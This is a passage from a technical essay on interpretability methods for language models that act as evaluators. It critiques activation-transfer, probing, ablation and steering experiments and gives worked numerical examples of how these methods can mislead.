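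Another experiment provides some evidence against the high-number explanation. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the model's activations while it rated a good example, then copied them into a run in which it would have given a negative verbal label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the label to the positive one in at least 99% of cases on four tasks and 66% on the fifth. The model never answered "5", so the copied activations must have carried more than a number.

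Copying the evaluator's whole pattern of activations also copies information about the good text, and later layers could use that information to form a new judgement, so success doesn't show that the evaluator had already computed a verdict.

In the other four models, the label changed in more than half of cases for only two of the 19 combinations of model and task, and in fewer than 10% of cases for 11. Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the formatters, partly because some tasks, such as the logic task, have three competing labels. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might instead be specific to the rating format in these cases. If successes count as support for a shared evaluator and failures are attributed to the formatters, the transfer experiment can't refute their account. Testing it requires independent evidence of what the formatters do in each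 model.

It is also unclear how specialised the evaluator is. When Feldhus and colleagues disabled it in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 79% to 18%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components lowered it only to 56%. In the other four models, disabling the evaluator did less damage than disabling random components on all but one knowledge test, though Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the clinical questions still fell from 78% to 48%. Judging evidently uses some of the same components as answering factual questions, at least in the smaller models.

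### The best probe and the best steering direction

Researchers often steer with the direction of a trained probe, but the best direction for detecting a signal may be a poor one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this with a family of directions:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

Here δ is the difference between the class means, Σ_W is the within-class covariance, and *I* is the identity matrix. As λ increases, the direction moves from the linear discriminant toward the difference of means.

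For example, suppose the class means differ by 2 on each of two uncorrelated coordinates, whose variances within each class are 9 and 1. With λ = 0, the probe's weights point along (1, 9), because the first coordinate is noisier, and its AUROC is 0.93. With λ = 5, the average of the two variances, the weights point along (1, 2.3) and the AUROC is 0.89. The difference of means points along (1, 1) and has an AUROC of 0.81. But if the model's answer depends on how far an activation lies along (1, 1), the difference of means is the best direction for steering. Moving the activation the same distance along (1, 9) would have 78% of the effect.

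Sadeghi and Becker tested the family on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions and positive and negative Yelp reviews. For a fair comparison, they scaled each push to change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had a λ close to the average variance within the classes, while the best steering direction was nearer to the difference of means. Steering worked better along directions nearer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means, but for truthfulness, steering along a direction at or near the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means.

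For sentiment, the best probes at first steered about as well as the difference of means, but Sadeghi and Becker had trained those probes on longer passages than the ones they steered on. With matching texts, a direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 22–54% of the effect of the difference of means. In Gemma, however, removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompts made this direction steer 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, although a direction slightly further along the family was better still.

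### When removing a direction changes nothing

Sadeghi and Becker added and rotated directions but didn't remove any. The angles they report still support the earlier objection to ablating quality probes, that removing a probe's direction can leave most of the signal in place. Near the best probes, the cosine between the probe direction and the difference of class means was 0.25 to 0.46, so projecting out the probe direction would leave 89% to 97% of the distance between the class means.

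Some of the remaining distance may not matter to the model. In Gemma, the difference of means seems to include a large component that neither separates the classes nor steers the model. The null result is still somewhat informative. Projecting out a probe's weights gives every activation the same score, so a later part of the model that computed exactly that score would lose the information it used. If the output doesn't change, the model probably doesn't depend on that score alone.

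Redundancy can also hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose two perpendicular directions each add 4 to the log-odds of the right verdict. With both, the model gives that verdict a probability of 99.97%. Removing one lowers the probability only to 98.2%, so the most likely verdict stays the same. Someone who counted only changed verdicts would conclude that the model didn't use the direction, even though it had supplied half the log-odds. Measuring the log-odds would reveal the loss, unless the rest of the model compensated for it.

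Redundancy of this kind seems to be common in larger judges. Feldhus and colleagues split a task's examples in half and traced a circuit for each half. In the larger models, the two circuits had mostly the same components but often different connections. The researchers infer that these models send judgements through several equivalent pathways. Models could also lose more connections and still perform a task when it used verbal labels than when it used ratings.

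A stronger test is to erase all the linear information about the label, as LEACE does, and retrain a probe to confirm that none is left. If the judgements then stay the same, the model doesn't need that information at those tokens in that layer. But attention may still bring it in from other tokens, so the experimenter has to erase it there too. Before interpreting a null result on a second task, the experimenter should also check that the same ablation disrupts judgements on the task that supplied the direction. If it doesn't, the null result can't show what the two tasks do or don't share.

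### When adding a direction changes the answer

A large steering effect can also be misleading, because steering may change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the model's answer depends only on the second coordinate, which is 0 for every statement. The direction (1, 1) separates true from false statements perfectly, and adding it changes the answer, but only by changing the second coordinate. The model never uses the truth signal in the first coordinate.

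Difference of means would avoid this mistake, because the second coordinate doesn't differ between the classes. A direction trained for its effect on the output might not avoid it. Feldhus and colleagues trained such a direction inside one attention head of Gemma-3-12B, so that swapping activations along it between two prompts would transfer the rating. In the example, swapping only along (1, 1) would still disturb the second coordinate, but copying the whole activation from a false statement would leave the answer unchanged.

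There is evidence that Feldhus and colleagues' trained direction is not an artefact of this kind. Scores along it had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings of sentence similarity, so activations along it vary with the property being judged. However, this doesn't show that the variation produces the model's ratings.

A steering effect is better evidence that the model ordinarily uses a direction if it appears at a strength within the normal range of the activations than if it requires an extreme value. Feldhus and colleagues' main steering results use a strength of twice the average difference between high-rated and low-rated examples. Lu and colleagues set their limits on steering strength by finding where value judgements stopped changing steadily, and those limits may be well outside the range that ordinary prompts produce.

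Some answers also change when a model is steered in almost any direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, this raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect also raised it, by 1 to 9 points. On questions where the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, steering towards "I don't know" raised the share by only 2 to 5 points. An effect on another task is therefore hard to interpret without random directions for comparison, especially if the model was already undecided.

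Even when a direction passes these checks, two tasks may share only the last step. If a model assesses grammar and logic separately but uses the same mechanism to choose both ratings, steering that mechanism would change both. An experimenter could look for an earlier shared step by placing the text before the question and rating scale, and steering only the text's tokens. A change in the ratings would then be harder to attribute to a direction for high numbers or favourable answers.
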